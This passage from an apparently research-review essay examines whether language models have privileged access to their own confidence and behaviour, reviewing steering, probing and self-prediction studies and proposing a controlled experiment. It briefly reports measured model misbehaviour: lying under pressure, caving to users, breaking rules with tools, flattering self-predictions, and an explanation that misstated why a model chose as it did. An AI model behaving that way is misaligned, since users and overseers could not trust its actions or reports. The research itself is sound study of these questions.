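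The steering clearly changed whether Gemma abstained. It is less clear that it did so by changing Gemma's confidence in its answer. The researchers sorted the questions by a margin,

$$m = \max_{i \le 4} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}},$$

where $C_i$ is the probability of option $i$. The vector $v$ therefore includes the tendency to abstain itself, and adding it might simply make the fifth option more or less attractive. The researchers calculated that 67% of the effect came from a shift of probability between the four answers and the option to abstain, and 26% from a change in how confidence led to a decision. But Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option had the highest probability. The shift that accounts for the 67% is almost the same thing as the decision it is supposed to explain.

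#### Could the signal be familiarity?

The 25 high-confidence questions may have been about better-known subjects, in which case $v$ would partly measure familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues found known-entity directions that change refusals in much the same way as $v$ does. The study controlled for difficulty, topic and retrieval, but not for how well Gemma recognised the names in a question.

One result suggests that familiarity with the subject isn't the whole explanation. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, Gemma's activations predicted almost none of the variation in its later confidence, even though a signal based only on the subject's name should already have been present. The activations predicted much more after the options appeared. Familiarity with the names among the options could still contribute.

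The signal that guided abstention also only weakly predicted whether answers were correct. A probe on Gemma's activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of the option probabilities. The study concludes that internal confidence, rather than privileged access to correctness, drives abstention.

#### Confidence as readiness to commit

A follow-up by the study's first author, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), sharpens this distinction. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence before being told that they could either show their answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Averaged over all the tests, verbal confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. The probability of the answer showed no reliable difference.

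Any score that determines a choice will predict that choice better than it predicts the truth, even if the score is a genuine estimate of correctness. To allow for this, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that the answer's probability could predict. In the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness with a median of only 0.49. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

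So verbal confidence seems to depend on an internal state that also guides behaviour, as the third and fourth premises require. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering the activations at the token next to the answer raises or lowers the confidence the model later states. But this state seems closer to a readiness to stand by the answer than to an estimate of whether the answer is right.

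A model's report about itself can also depend on an internal state without measuring the state it was asked about. When Martorell and Bianchi used mood probes to steer models, the models' ratings of their own moods moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases. But the ratings were more closely related to the probe for the mood being rated than to the probes for other moods in only 9 of the 32.

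### Information that a model has but doesn't report

Xia and colleagues give an example of a model that didn't fully report its own state. They asked Qwen2.5-72B for the word that means a belief in managing international relations without other countries. It answered "isolationism" all 21 times. The intended word was "unilateralism", which it could pick from a list. When they rejected its answer and gave it the option to say that the word was on the tip of its tongue, it said that it didn't know the word. But when they told it that the word began with "u", it answered "unilateralism" all 20 times.

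Few cases were this clear, but the pattern was common. When a model had failed to name an English word 21 times, giving it the first letter led to the right word in 61.6% of cases, compared with 11.2% when it tried again without it. Models were about equally likely to recognise a word whether or not they claimed to have it on the tip of their tongue. Before trying, they also stated how confident they were that they would recognise the word, but this confidence was close to chance at predicting whether they would name it. Measures computed from the model, such as P(True) and the spread of its sampled answers, were better predictors.

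Models can even do worse than an observer would at recalling their own output. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six Gemma and Llama models the first word of each pair and either supplied the second or had the model invent it. The models later identified who had produced each second word and rated their confidence.

When this question came straight after each pair, the models identified their own words every time, and they were more confident when they were right. When it came after a block of pairs, they identified only 48% of their own words and 66% of the supplied ones, where guessing would give 50%. Confidence was no longer significantly related to accuracy once the analysis controlled for the model and the conditions. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering, with the odds of giving a higher rating varying 40-fold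 between models. Telling the models after each judgement whether they were right improved their accuracy on their own words, but further weakened the link between confidence and accuracy.

An observer with the transcript could look up who had supplied each word. The result counts against the first premise because even weak self-knowledge disappeared when the task changed. But it concerns memory of a conversation, and confidence about facts might be more robust to such a change.

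### Predicting other behaviour

A model that could predict its own behavior in general would have a broader kind of self-knowledge than one that could predict only whether its answers are correct. Recent results conflict on whether models can predict their behavior in this broader way.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps to predict its next one. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first would decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. If the explanation raises the accuracy of these predictions from $A_0$ to $A_1$, the normalised gain is

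$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

A rise from 70% to 79% would count as a 30% gain because it removes 9 of the 30 points of error. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from a different model that had made the same decision helped less, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this difference as evidence of privileged access.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation cited a preference for not intervening, but it chose to swerve when the men and women were swapped.

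Blandfort and Pawar (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Strangers to Themselves*. Across nine evaluations, they measured how often 12 models did things like give in to a user's objections, lie under pressure and break rules. Each model then predicted its own rates. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
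|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The same items, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' average predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' average behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI in general. The last two rows have an advantage because averaging over several models cancels out some of their errors. But Blandfort and Pawar also compared single models and found that a model's predictions fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. Asking about "you" mainly made the predictions more flattering.

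Of the nine evaluations, the one that measured capability is the closest to a test of whether models know when they are correct. The models largely found the same subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, which left little room for a model to show self-knowledge. The negative result is stronger evidence in the evaluations of whether models followed rules while using tools, where up to 97% of the variation was model-specific.

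Mayne and colleagues took explanations of a decision the model had just made and tested them on almost identical cases, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for forecasts over a range of situations. A model may well be able to describe what mattered in a particular case without having an accurate picture of its general habits. The explanations could also be useful even if the model had no access to the original decision. For example, a model that tends to give a lot of weight to age may mention age in its explanation because of that same tendency.

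Training can improve self-prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. The overview calls the evidence mixed, contrasting this result with work by Song and colleagues in which models' judgements about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. Blandfort and Pawar note that training a model on its own record also changes its behaviour, so its predictions may partly describe the model as it was before that training.

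Access to a model's activations doesn't always help an observer either. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviors such as Gemma 3 27B misreading a short function because of its parameter names. Renaming the parameters reduced the misreadings from 26 of 30 responses to 1. The researchers asked other models to predict the effects of such edits, and gave some of them tools that describe a model's activations in words. The tools changed the predictions but made them worse as often as better, so they brought no improvement over reading the conversation alone. Useful private information may be scarce, or current tools may be unable to extract it.

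### When an outsider does equally well

A model may be using information about its internal state even if an outside observer predicts its errors just as well. For example, the model might detect that it has failed to retrieve a fact, while the observer predicts the same failure from how obscure the question is.

This objection is correct. Results like those of Xiao and colleagues show that a model's confidence can be accurate without privileged access, so accurate confidence doesn't prove that a model has such access. But the results don't show that models lack it.

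A better test is whether adding the model's confidence improves the outsider's prediction. Suppose each has an AUROC of 0.80 on its own. If their errors are independent and both scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, combining them gives an AUROC of 0.88. If the combination stays at 0.80, the model's confidence contains no useful information that the outsider lacks. Comparing their separate AUROCs would not distinguish these two cases.

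But the objection only leaves open the possibility that the model consults its own state, so it can't by itself support a claim of strong self-knowledge. Steering experiments can provide some evidence that the model does this, as long as the direction they manipulate represents knowledge of the fact rather than familiarity or a tendency to abstain.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

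The main difficulty is that familiar subjects, easy questions and known facts tend to occur together. Researchers could separate them by controlling what a model learns.

Researchers could start with three identical copies of a language model, A, B and C, and invent 1,000 people with ten facts each. For each person, they would train A on five of the facts, chosen at random, B on the other five, and C on none. They would add sentences that mention the person without giving any of the ten facts, so that each name appears equally often in all three sets of training text. Some facts would appear once and others dozens of times, so that A would learn some well and others barely.

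A would then answer all 10,000 questions, state its confidence in each answer and decide whether to give the answer or abstain. C would be the outside observer. After training on A's graded answers about some of the people, it would predict whether A's answers about the rest were correct, given both the question and A's answer. B would be a poor outside observer because it would know many of the facts that A lacks and could use them to grade A's answers. B would be useful as a check, since its confidence should be high on the questions where A's is low, and vice versa.

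The researchers would compute the AUROC separately for each person, so that familiarity with the name couldn't affect the score. C's predictions would show how much an observer can learn from the answers themselves, for example if A tends to say "London" whenever it has to guess.

To test causation, they would compute the average difference between A's activations after it answered questions about facts it had read and facts it hadn't, with both sets of facts about the same people. They would then add this difference to A's activations on new questions. As controls, they would add random vectors of the same length, and a familiarity direction computed from names A had read and names it hadn't. They would also ask A how confident another model should be in the same answer, in case the change made A more positive about everything.

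| What A's confidence depends on | AUROC within one person | Effect of adding the known-fact direction |
|---|---|---|
| What anyone can see in the question and answer | No higher than C's | None |
| Familiarity with the name | About 0.5 | None |
| A's own memory of the fact | Higher than C's | Higher confidence and fewer abstentions |

The results could also be mixed. If A's AUROC were higher than C's but adding the direction changed nothing, A's confidence would contain private information from a source that the direction did not capture. If adding the direction raised A's stated confidence but left its abstentions unchanged, A would be able to report what it remembers without using that information to decide when to answer.
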